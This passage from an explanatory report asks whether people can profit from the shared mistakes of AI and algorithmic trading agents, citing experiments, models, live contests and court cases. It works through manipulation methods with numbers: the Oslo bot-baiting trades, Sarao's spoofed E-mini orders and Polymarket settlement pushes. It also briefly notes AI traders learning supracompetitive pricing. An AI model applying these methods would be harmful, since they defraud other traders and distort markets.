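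Many trading agents are likely to see the same news item. Of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read the news and 12 ran on models from the GPT-4 family. These are academic prototypes, so commercial agents may be more varied.

### What could a person earn from a shared mistake?

The simulated market of Ross and colleagues had no human arbitrageur, only language models, noise traders and a market maker. Any profit for a person is therefore inferred from how far the price strayed.

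A trader who correctly spots the agents' shared mistake can still lose money. Suppose the agents believe the false commentary and value an asset worth 120 at only 96, so the price falls to 96. A trader who knows the true value buys. Then the true value drops to 90, as it did in the simulation, while the agents still apply the same discount. The price falls to 72, and the trader has lost a quarter of their money despite being right both times that the asset was underpriced. To profit, they need the commentary to stop, or the asset to pay out, before the value changes or their money runs out.

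Prediction markets reduce this problem because every bet pays out on a known date. The rules that Begin and colleagues used make it possible to estimate what a shared mistake would be worth. A share in an answer pays $1 if that answer is right. An automated market maker raises the price of an answer as traders buy it. If someone pushes the price of an answer from p to p′ and it turns out to be right, their profit is

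$100 × ln(p′/p).

The agents were usually 90–100% confident, and each one bought whenever its confidence exceeded the price. Suppose they push their favourite answer to 90 cents, leaving the other at 10 cents. A person who buys the other answer until it costs 30 cents gets 135 shares for about $25. If that answer is right, the profit is 100 × ln 3, or about $110.

The person could profit without knowing when the agents were wrong, by betting against them every time the price reached 90 cents, as long as the agents were right less than about 81% of the time at that price. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time. If that also held at 90 cents, the bet would earn about $19 a question on average. But the agents may well be right 81% of the time on questions where they all agree, since many of those are easy. The person would therefore need a record of how the agents had done at different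 prices.

The profit in this example comes from the agents' overconfidence. One overconfident agent among many careful traders would barely move the price, but ten copies of it would keep pushing the price in the same direction.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), reached a more reassuring conclusion about language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, but replaced the people with four language models: two versions of Claude, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each trader received a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time, and could also see the price and the earlier trades.

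Herding here means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority of earlier trades. The models acted on their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in one version and 6% in the other, while the models never herded. When the models ignored their signal and still traded, they traded against the majority.

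In the first version, traders always do best to follow their private signal, because the price already reflects the information from earlier trades. In the second, there is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value from 50. The market maker doesn't know whether one has, so it adjusts the price cautiously. A trader who receives a signal knows that an event has happened and that the earlier trades probably came from other informed traders, so it can be profitable to follow those trades instead of the signal.

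When Hansen and Lee presented the work again in 2026, they gave an example in which the price was 62. Of the previous six traders, four had bought, one had sold and one had not traded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would sell after a bad signal, and it calculated a gain of about 32. But it had ignored the earlier trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad signal. Claude would lose 21 on average by selling at 62, and a trader who bought instead would gain 21 on average.

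Opportunities of this kind arose in 37% of decisions, but all four models missed every one. The professionals had about as many and took roughly one in ten. The models therefore shared a mistake even in an experiment that found less herding.

Changing the colours of the signals exposed another shared weakness. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were swapped. In a quarter of decisions, the models got both signals backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad, even though the instructions explained what the colours meant.

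### Acting alike without copying

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because agents can act alike without copying each other. If 100 agents each follow their own signal, and each signal is right 70% of the time, about 70 agents trade in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one. If all 100 follow the same signal instead, they are all right 70% of the time and all wrong the rest. No agent herds in either case, as Hansen and Lee define herding.

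The Federal Reserve experiment resembles the first case, and the false commentary in the simulation by Ross and colleagues resembles the second. An agent that relies on its own information and ignores the crowd adds variety only if its information differs from everyone else's. Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a conference, pointed out that almost everything available to an AI is public, and asked what would count as its private information. A fund might have its own research, but thousands of small investors whose agents read the same headlines would have little private information. Hansen and Lee say their work doesn't cover what happens when many traders rely on the same model.

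Whether agents make the same mistakes also depends on the kind of agent. In *Ex Machina*, a simulation study, AI agents decided whether to withdraw early from an investment fund, where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Q-learning agents converged on withdrawing too early. Language models came closer to the best choice in theory, but they differed in their predictions of what the others would do, which made it harder for them to coordinate. So models that react identically to a headline may still disagree when they have to predict each other's actions. By contrast, in Ballestero and colleagues' naming game, copies of a model often chose the same answer even when they were supposed to differ.

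An outsider has the best chance of profiting from mistakes that come from a shared source the outsider can see, such as a false story or a habit of ignoring other people's trades. But new instructions can remove such a habit. When Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on maximising profit in the second version of their experiment, the models went from never following the crowd to following it profitably in 47% of decisions. Their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.

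## Can a human, rather than another machine, take the profit?

Anyone who spots a shared mistake among AI agents can trade against it, but another machine may do so first. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when machine-learning traders earn more than people, and found that the most sophisticated people always earn more than the machines. This result depends heavily on what the model allows each side to know.

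### Who trades and what they see

The model has one asset, which trades in repeated rounds. Its true value, v, changes every round and averages zero, so a negative value just means that the asset is worth less than usual. Someone who buys x units at price p makes a profit of

(v − p)x − (γ/2)x²,

where the second term is a trading cost that grows with the size of the order. The best order is the trader's estimate of v, minus the price, divided by γ. If γ is 1 and a trader thinks the asset is worth 4 more than it costs, they buy 4 units and expect to make 16 − 8 = 8.

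Noise traders place random orders. Each human trader sees a private signal, which is the true value plus an error. Naive humans use their own signal correctly but ignore what the price reveals about the other humans' signals. Sophisticated humans use both their signal and the price, and also work out how the other traders will behave. The AI traders have no signal and see only the price.

### Why the AI traders become alike

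Each AI trader uses Q-learning to choose a trading rule, such as "buy half a unit for every dollar the price is below normal". It keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each rule earns, and picks a rule with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature, τ, sets how much the trader experiments. If two rules have estimates of 1 and 0.5, the trader picks the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time when τ is 0.5, and 99% when τ is 0.1.

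The AI traders start with different estimates and settings, but they all learn from the same prices. They give each new result less weight than the last, so luck gradually averages out. Dou and colleagues prove that the traders converge, on average, on the rule a fully rational person without a private signal would follow, which is to estimate the value from the price alone and trade on the difference between the two. The researchers call this algorithmic herding, although no trader copies another.

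The proof works only if a rule's profit doesn't depend too strongly on what the other AI traders do. Formally, 4θ/τ must be less than 1, where θ measures that dependence.

These traders all use the same rule, which is the best one available to anyone who sees only the price. They are not making a mistake, unlike the language models that followed false commentary.

### What each group earns

When traders place the best order for their own estimate, their average profit works out as

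[average of (v − p)² − average of (v − estimate)²] / 2γ.

Traders make money if their estimates are more accurate than the price. A sophisticated human has the price and a private signal, while an AI trader has only the price. The human's estimate is therefore more accurate, so the human earns more. The model almost guarantees this result, because a sophisticated human could always ignore the signal and trade as the AI traders do.

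A naive human relies on the signal alone, so the comparison with an AI trader depends on whether the signal or the price is the better guide. Random orders make the price a worse guide. Let σz be the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, σv that of the asset's value, and ψ the quantity of human traders. The price's precision, divided by the signal's, can never exceed

(ψσv / 2γσz)².

If σz is greater than ψσv/2γ, this ratio is below 1 and even naive humans earn more than the AI traders. The paper's example has 0.3 units of naive humans, 0.3 of sophisticated humans and 0.4 of AI traders, with γ and σv both equal to 1, so the threshold is 0.6/2 = 0.30.

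A second threshold, calculated from the naive humans alone, is 0.3/2 = 0.15. When σz is below this, AI traders earn more than naive humans for some range of signal quality. The theorems don't determine what happens between 0.15 and 0.30, but solving the equations for this example shows that the range disappears once σz reaches about 0.25.

The AI traders' range covers signals of middling quality. When signals are very good, naive humans learn more from them than from the price. When signals are very poor, people's orders contain so little information that the AI traders can't learn much from the price.

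The table shows average profits per round in this example, calculated from the model's equations, when the signal's error varies as much as the value.

| Noise trading (σz) | Quantity of AI traders | Each AI trader | Each naive human | Each sophisticated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
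| 0.8 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

In the quiet market in the first row, the AI traders make almost nothing, but they beat the naive humans because the naive humans lose money. In the noisier market, all three groups profit from the noise traders' random orders, and the AI traders earn the least.

The last three rows show crowding. As more AI traders follow the same rule, their orders remove the price gaps that the rule exploits, and each trader's profit falls to zero. Human profits also fall by more than half, because the AI traders compete for the same random orders, but humans keep the part that comes from their private signals.

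The humans in this model earn more than the AI traders without profiting from the AIs' mistakes. The AI traders never lose money on average, as long as they have finished learning and the market stays the same.

### When the market changes after training

The model does give humans a chance to profit when AI traders learn in one market and then trade in another. Suppose they learn in the quiet market when every human is naive. Naive humans ignore each other's information, so good news doesn't raise the price enough. When the price is 1 above normal, the value is 1.2 above normal on average, so the AI traders learn to buy when the price rises.

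If half the humans become sophisticated, they push the price far enough on their own, and the AI traders' extra buying takes it too far. Each AI trader loses about 0.04 a round. A sophisticated human earns 0.07, compared with the 0.06 they would earn against AI traders that had learned in the new market.

The extra 0.01 is a small gain from knowing how the AI traders learned, and it would last only until they learned again. But it shows that an AI trader can be perfectly adapted to its training and still be exploitable. Dou and colleagues conclude that how sophisticated AI traders become depends on the people whose trading they learn from.

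### Do AI agents lack private information?

The model's humans differ from its AI traders mainly in having private signals. The researchers made this choice to keep the ability to learn from prices separate from any advantage in information. The signals represent "soft" information that people pick up themselves, such as what a supplier mentions during a visit.

Many trading agents now receive far more than price data. ThinkAdvisor (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a test in which the investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten AI models company filings, analysts' forecasts, earnings-call transcripts, economic data and up to ten web searches. In the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time.

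All of that information is public, but what matters in the model is whether the price already reflects it. If an agent reads a filing in seconds, its conclusion can work like a private signal until slower traders catch up, so such an agent belongs with the model's humans. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) does give AI traders private information, and those traders learn to keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement.

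Agents that read the same filing with the same language model may also share an error, which someone with other information could trade against. *The Limits of AI Trading* leaves out this weakness. In its model, the humans' errors are independent and cancel out in the price.

The model also overstates how well people use private information, which is worth little to someone who doesn't trust it. Even its naive humans use their own signals perfectly, whereas the finance professionals in the experiment that Hansen and Lee repeated with language models acted on theirs only about half the time.

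### Learning in a market of other learners

The convergence proof describes where the AI traders end up after unlimited practice. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) studied how well such traders learn when many practise together. They built a simulated market from data on ten American shares and filled it with agents that learn through neural networks. Returns in this market are partly predictable, because the demand that pushes a price up tends to fade. The agents must discover this by trading.

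The researchers compared the agents with ideal traders who see the same information but already understand how prices form. The agents learned the right general behaviour. For example, they bought more when the signals were favourable, and they made prices more efficient.

But their results fell short of the ideal when many of them traded at once. Agents learn by experimenting, and their experimental orders move the price. If one agent buys and another then tries a large purchase, pushing the price up, the first may credit its own rule for a lucky profit. As the number of agents grew, they increased their positions too aggressively, earned less than the ideal traders would have, and left more of the predictable pattern in prices.

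Someone who already understood the pattern could presumably take the profit the agents missed. The study did not include such a trader, who would also have to cope with the agents' random orders. It does suggest that a strategy can look better in a test on past prices than in a market full of other learners, because past prices don't react to experiments.

### People against robots in the laboratory

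Researchers have run experiments with people and trading programs in the same market since 2001. Das, Hanson and colleagues ran the first ones at IBM and reported them in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*. In a continuous double auction, anyone can post an offer to buy or sell, or accept someone else's, at any time. Each trader has a private limit, such as what a unit is worth to them, and earns the difference between that limit and the price.

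The programs were simple. One, called ZIP, adds a profit margin to its limit and adjusts the margin as the market moves. With a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10%, it offers to sell at $2.20. IBM ran six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and programs. To give people a chance, the researchers made the programs pause for about one second at a time in five experiments and about five seconds in the other.

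The robots won all six. They earned 41% more than the people on average (10,381 against 7,358), according to *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (2011), a review for the UK government. The robots made 102.6% of what they would have made if every trade had taken place at the theoretical market price, and the people made 87.6%.

Prices in these mixed markets also stayed far from the theoretical price, unlike prices in markets with only people or only robots. Mixing the two created opportunities to profit, and the robots took most of the gains. The people in these experiments lacked the advantage that makes people win in *The Limits of AI Trading*, which is information the robots don't have. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether people can exploit a program they have studied in advance.

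No one published a replication of the work until 2011. In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, De Luca and Cliff found that a newer program, GDX, did better against people than ZIP did. In a second paper that year, *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, they found that another program did better still.

Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) tested whether it helps people to know that they are trading alongside robots that look for simple arbitrage. In 18 sessions, the market was more efficient when people knew about the robots. When they didn't know, it was less efficient than a market with no robots. This means that people traded differently when they knew about the robots, though they didn't necessarily earn more.

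People can also miss obvious profits. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) cite two laboratory studies in which participants failed to exploit arbitrage opportunities, even though the opportunities in one study were easy to spot.

Language models may be easier rivals than purpose-built programs. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most. People playing against other people did about as well as language models playing against other language models.

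### Language models with real money

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. Four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

The next round, later that November, moved to tokens that track American technology shares. Eight models each entered four contests with different conditions. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. They traded too often and at the wrong times. In the contest where models could see their rivals' performance, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best result of the round, while Qwen made 1,418 trades.

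A second full season had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The results therefore come from models that are about a year old, and each round lasted only around two weeks. But other contests had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that the typical model made money in only two. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a group of models trading real money lost an average of 22.6% in a month on the prediction market Kalshi, but only 1.1% on its rival Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets.

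A model that loses money isn't necessarily exploitable. Part of the loss goes on fees, and someone who took the opposite side of every trade would pay fees as well. They would also have to know in advance which model would lose. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades, as Sina reports, so it was hard to predict from its record that it would make 1,418 in a single contest in the next round.

Outsiders had an unusually good chance to profit from the models in the first season, because the models' trades, positions and reasoning were all public (Datawallet, *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*). No published account shows anyone doing so. The models' trading accounts were probably too small to matter. With $10,000 and the maximum borrowing of 20 times that amount, a model could hold a position of about $200,000, which would hardly move the price of a major cryptocurrency.

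Some habits did persist. Claude rarely bet on falling prices in the first season, and it again mostly bet on rises in the next round. If Claude managed a large share of the money in some market, anticipating that habit might be profitable. But different models in the contests made very different decisions from the same instructions, so a market with several kinds of model would be harder to predict.

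### Who makes money on prediction markets?

Prediction markets offer the best evidence on who takes the profit, because every bet eventually settles and Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades. Automated traders earned $133 million although they picked the right side 49.9% of the time, while small human traders lost money despite being right 51.3% of the time.

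The difference came from the prices they paid. A share that pays $1 and costs 50 cents is profitable for someone who is right 55% of the time. At 85 cents, the buyer has to be right more than 85% of the time to make money. People often bought after the price had risen, so they paid too much even when they were right.

Automated traders also earned money by posting offers and waiting for others to accept them. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that successful Polymarket traders in general also earned money this way. Across 588 million trades, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

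Kalshi's election markets are similarly concentrated. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of the money traded. They were the only group to profit, making 1.5 cents per dollar traded. Users who made a single trade lost 56 cents per dollar.

None of these studies can establish whether a busy account belongs to an independent program or to a person with good software, but they do show that profits rarely go to people who trade occasionally by hand.

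The losers' mistakes are often predictable. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets where the answer is usually "no". Market makers profit from this. The language models that Spiro tested also overestimated the chance of "yes", so agents built on similar models could lose money to the same market makers.

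### Speed, capital and information

Traders on Polymarket have used arbitrage to profit from obvious pricing errors. If a "yes" share costs 48 cents and the matching "no" share costs 49, buying both for 97 cents guarantees a $1 payout. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million in a year from errors like this, including those across the different outcomes of one event. The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions. Another trader bought both sides of a bet for less than two cents each and made $58,983 from that single trade.

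Some of the top accounts traded slowly enough for a person to have done it by hand. One made $768,566 from 211 transactions, or about four a week. But some of that profit may not have come from arbitrage, because the researchers counted purchases up to about an hour apart as one trade. Someone who buys "yes" and waits half an hour for a cheaper "no" is taking a risk.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter rules to trades between different outcomes and found only $291,424 for the same year. Over a longer period it found $1.12 million, nearly all from trades that used a Polymarket tool for converting shares into cash before the event is over.

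Suppose three candidates are running. A "no" share on candidate A and another on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same as $1 in cash plus a "yes" share on C, so the tool lets traders swap one for the other. If the two "no" shares together cost $1.20 and the "yes" share sells for 25 cents, the trader makes 5 cents immediately.

Competition has nearly eliminated this opportunity. The typical profit on a conversion was about $1 until mid-2024 but had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026. The ten most profitable accounts made about three quarters of the profit.

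Other gaps lasted longer because they paid badly. Of 624 gaps that Gebele and colleagues examined in spring 2026, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes, which gives a person plenty of time. Almost all the gaps they found were of a kind the tool can't convert, so a trader has to wait for the event to end. Someone who spends $9,800 on shares that will pay $10,000 in six months earns only about 2%. Traders who held complete sets of shares until the end made just $32,000 in total. The gaps that closed within the hour typically lasted about 16 seconds or less.

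A person who can't react in seconds, and doesn't want to lock up money for a small return, needs to know something that the price doesn't yet reflect. Such opportunities can last for days. In Della Vedova's study, automated traders bought an average of more than eight days before the outcome, compared with about three days for casual traders. Roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage came from this timing. Placing an order a week ahead doesn't require speed, so a well-informed person could do the same.

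Fast programs also have weaknesses. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes someone who used ten accounts to post fake price gaps and lure an arbitrage bot into buying.

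## Have people made money by outguessing trading bots?

Some people have made money by working out how a trading program reacts and then triggering that reaction. In Oslo, two day traders drove a robot's prices up with small purchases and then sold to it. Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader, used large orders that he meant to cancel. In January 2026, someone on Polymarket apparently bought bets from bots and then moved the price that decided those bets.

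### The robot in Oslo

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby traded shares online, mostly from home. In late 2007 and early 2008, they made money from a market-making robot that belonged to Timber Hill, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers. The robot usually offered to buy and sell three thinly traded Norwegian shares all day. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in their case, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the two men noticed that the robot moved both its buying and selling prices after a trade, no matter how few shares had changed hands.

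A market maker has good reason to raise its prices after someone buys, because the buyer may know something the market maker doesn't. But the robot reacted to purchases of ten shares as well as purchases of a thousand, even though the smaller purchases were much weaker evidence of this.

In an invented example of the method, the robot sells shares at 100 kroner and buys them at 99, trading up to 1,000 at a time. It raises both prices by half a krone after each sale and lowers them by the same amount after each purchase. A person buys 1,000 shares at 100, then four lots of ten at 100.5, 101, 101.5 and 102. The robot's buying price is now 101.5, so the person sells it 1,000 shares at that price and the remaining 40 at 101. The person has spent 104,050 kroner and received 105,540, a profit of 1,490 before fees.

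The method depends on small purchases being enough to move the price. If it took 1,000 shares to move the price each time, the person would end up with 5,000 shares at an average cost of 101 kroner. The robot would lower its price as they sold, so they would get only 100.5 kroner per share on average and lose 2,500 kroner.

Larsen and Veiby also did the reverse, pushing the price down with small sales before buying the shares back. They needed a quiet market because other people's orders would have disrupted the pattern. They often finished within a few minutes.

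Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 runs of this kind and Larsen with 30. Before brokers' fees, Veiby gained 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442, together worth roughly $75,000 at the time. They averaged about 5,500 kroner a run and lost money on some. The published judgment omits the men's names, but Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* gives similar sums for each man. The two men did not know each other, which suggests the robot's pattern was fairly easy to spot.

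### Why the court acquitted them

Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner respectively. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, but on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

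The men won even though the wording of the law covered their trades. As the prosecutor, Knudsen, emphasised in *Robotsaken* (2012), all five judges agreed that the trades sent misleading signals and created artificial prices. The judges disagreed about an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that the wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish.

The majority applied the exception, though with some doubt. Two expert witnesses had told the court that traders generally accepted this kind of behaviour. The men had acted openly, given no false information and traded on a small scale. They usually bought less than the robot was offering, so in the experts' view other traders had no reason to think the share was too cheap. The men had also made the market more efficient, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

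The majority also considered what a robot's owner can reasonably expect. A firm may choose a simple program even if other traders sometimes take advantage of it, because a better one could cost more than the losses. The judges were reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to a pattern the firm had chosen.

The two dissenting judges pointed out that the men had created the artificial prices solely to profit from them. They thought someone who finds such a flaw should report it to the regulator. They also rejected the comparison with exploiting a bad human trader, who would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot carried on for months because nobody responsible for it had spotted the problem. The damage may also have spread beyond Timber Hill, since the price swings affected derivatives that the bank DnB had issued on one of the shares.

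The robot's mistake was no worse than a beginner's, but it lasted long enough for two people to find it separately and use it dozens of times. Larsen later described a similar lapse at the bank UBS, which forgot to set a minimum price on one of its programs. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a repost of a Financial Times report, he bought some shares cheaply and refused when UBS asked him to reverse the trade.

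### Fake orders in index futures

Sarao traded the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders can see how many contracts others are offering to buy and sell at the ten best prices on each side. A large surplus of sell orders suggests the price is about to fall, and many automated systems look for such imbalances. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, described how Sarao exploited this in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015).

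Sarao had a standard trading platform modified so that it could place several large sell orders at once and keep them slightly above the market price, close enough for other traders to see but too high for anyone to accept. On 4 May 2010, for example, when the lowest asking price was 1,172.50, his program offered 600 contracts at each of four prices from 1,173.25 to 1,174.00. Over the next 12 minutes, it changed each order 152 times to keep its distance as the market moved. It then cancelled all four without selling any contracts.

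While the fake orders were in place, Sarao typically sold real contracts and bought them back more cheaply. After cancelling the orders, he bought more contracts and sold them as the price recovered. He went through this cycle 31 times that day and made $876,823.

He made about $13.50 on each contract he bought and sold, barely more than the smallest possible price movement, worth $12.50 per contract. To make a large profit, he had to trade 130,030 contracts, more than all but four other traders in the market. His fake orders had to be large too. On the 12 days the CFTC examined most closely, they averaged 504 contracts, compared with seven for other traders' orders, and they sometimes made up 40% of all sell orders.

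The CFTC put his profit on those 12 days at $6.4 million. It put his profit from all E-mini trading over roughly five years at about $40 million, but that includes whatever he earned without spoofing. One of the 12 days was 6 May 2010, when the "flash crash" in American share prices occurred.

Sarao admitted the allegations. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he had to give up $12.9 million, pay a $25.7 million penalty and stop trading permanently. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He had spent four months in a London jail, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). By then he had lost most of his trading profits to fraudsters, as Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail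 Time for Flash Crash Trader* reports.

It is hard to say how much of Sarao's money came from bots, because people also watch the balance of orders and the CFTC did not separate people's losses from programs' losses. In the Oslo case, by contrast, Timber Hill's robot was on the other side of nearly every trade.

### A Saturday night on Polymarket

The Polymarket trade involved "UP" shares, which pay $1 if the price of XRP, a cryptocurrency, rises over a set period and nothing if it falls. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* reports that a trader bought so many UP shares late one Saturday that their price reached 70 cents, even though XRP had fallen by 0.3%. Market-making bots sold shares to the trader, who reportedly made $233,000.

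The bots' behaviour would have made sense against an ordinary customer. If XRP is falling, an UP share is probably worth less than 50 cents, so selling one for 70 cents should be profitable. But CoinMarketCap describes a trade coordinated between Polymarket and the XRP market, which suggests that the trader bought XRP near the end of the period to raise its price and make UP win. The bots seem to have traded as if their customer couldn't change the XRP price, which is risky on a weekend when little XRP is being traded.

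The reported profit of $233,000 calls for some caution. In one repost of the story, the trader bought 77,000 UP shares at an average of 48 cents. If UP won, each share would earn 52 cents, or about $40,000 in total. Earning $233,000 would take about 448,000 shares at that price, so the reported profit must include other purchases, probably in several contracts. Any loss on the XRP would also reduce the profit.

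### Who lost money on five-minute Bitcoin bets?

A single trade can't show who usually loses money to this tactic. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied 16,073 Polymarket contracts from February to April 2026. Each contract paid $1 on "up" if Bitcoin ended a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A single reading at the end, based on prices from many exchanges, decided the result.

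Moving that reading can be cheap. In a typical five-minute period, Bitcoin's price changed by only 0.066%, so a small push could reverse the result. Suppose a trader pays $2,000 for 20,000 "up" shares at 10 cents each, then buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin in the last few seconds and later sells it for 0.05% less, losing $850. If the push works 34% of the time, the shares pay $6,800 on average, leaving an expected profit of $3,950 before fees.

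Dai and colleagues found signs of such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket launched the contracts, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was much larger when the bet was still close to even. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

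The researchers then picked out the 1,613 contracts with the most lopsided trading at the end, where the imbalance in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the same period. When this trading went against a side that Polymarket gave at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other contracts.

A large order moves the price whatever its purpose, so the 34% figure doesn't prove that anyone meant to change the result. The trader might have been a market maker protecting itself against losses on "up" shares it had sold. But when one side is almost certain to win, a market maker has little left to protect against. In August 2026, Polymarket started to use an average price, soon calculated over the last 60 seconds, which made a ten-second push only a sixth as effective. The extra trading in close contests then disappeared,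 which is the strongest evidence of intent.

The table shows what each group gained or lost on Polymarket. It leaves out fees and any gains or losses on Bitcoin itself.

| Group | Accounts | 1,613 contracts with a large push | 14,460 other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

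The market makers were almost certainly bots, because a trader had to average at least 50 trades per contract, or one every six seconds, to be classed as one. They lost little to the pushes and made $2.5 million overall. As a close contest neared its end, they offered to trade about 64% fewer shares near the current price. Ordinary traders kept betting and took most of the losses. The people or programs behind the pushes were therefore mostly not making their money from market-making bots, although the ordinary traders may include other kinds of bot.

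The figures for manipulators and retail traders are less certain than they look. Nobody could see who had placed the orders on Binance, so Dai and colleagues classed an account as a likely manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the 1,613 contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Some of the 243,155 accounts would pass this test by luck. Removing the winners also makes the remaining traders' losses look larger.

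The same accounts roughly broke even on other contracts, but a group of lucky traders would have done the same. Dai and colleagues also followed 921 accounts that met the same test in the 79 days before Polymarket changed its rule. Their profit on contracts with a large push fell from $7.4 million in that period to $8,000 in the next 79 days. Lucky traders' profits would also have fallen in a new period, so this drop is weaker evidence than the change in trading on Binance.

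Manipulators and retail traders together gained $0.6 million from the market makers in contracts with a large push, but lost $3.1 million to them in the other contracts. This comparison doesn't depend on separating manipulators from retail traders, but it may still overstate the market makers' losses, because a market maker that made $2,000 on the pushed contracts would count as a manipulator.

The tactic also seems to work only on very short bets. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts used the same kind of price reading, but the extra imbalance at the end was only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price over fifteen minutes, so a small push is less likely to change which side wins.

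### Which cases come to light?

These cases are a biased sample of attempts to exploit bots, because most became public through an alarm, a prosecution or an unusually large profit. Larsen and Veiby's trades set off automatic warnings at the Oslo exchange, which examined well over 100 instances of unusual trading, according to Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*. Larsen told the Financial Times that his problems began when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades. Someone who found the same flaw and stuck to small trades might have gone unnoticed.

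The number of known cases also depends on what investigators know how to find. Sarao was only the second person to face criminal charges for spoofing, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. He then showed American officials how to recognise it, and they reprogrammed their detection software. Prosecutors later charged more than a dozen other people, some from high-frequency trading firms.

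Exchanges look for manipulation, so a list of cases drawn from their investigations makes outguessing bots seem more dishonest than it may usually be. A trader who simply buys ahead of a pension fund's trading program gives nobody a reason to investigate, so court cases can't show how common such traders are.

Failed attempts are also missing from these stories. If a thousand people try to outguess a bot and ten succeed, the ten are far more likely to make the news, so the stories are weak evidence of a newcomer's chances. Polymarket's public records are more useful because they include the losers. In the eight weeks that Dai and colleagues studied, the 242,107 retail and other accounts lost a combined $10.8 million on five-minute Bitcoin bets.

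## Do rival algorithms undercut each other or keep prices high, and who can profit from that?

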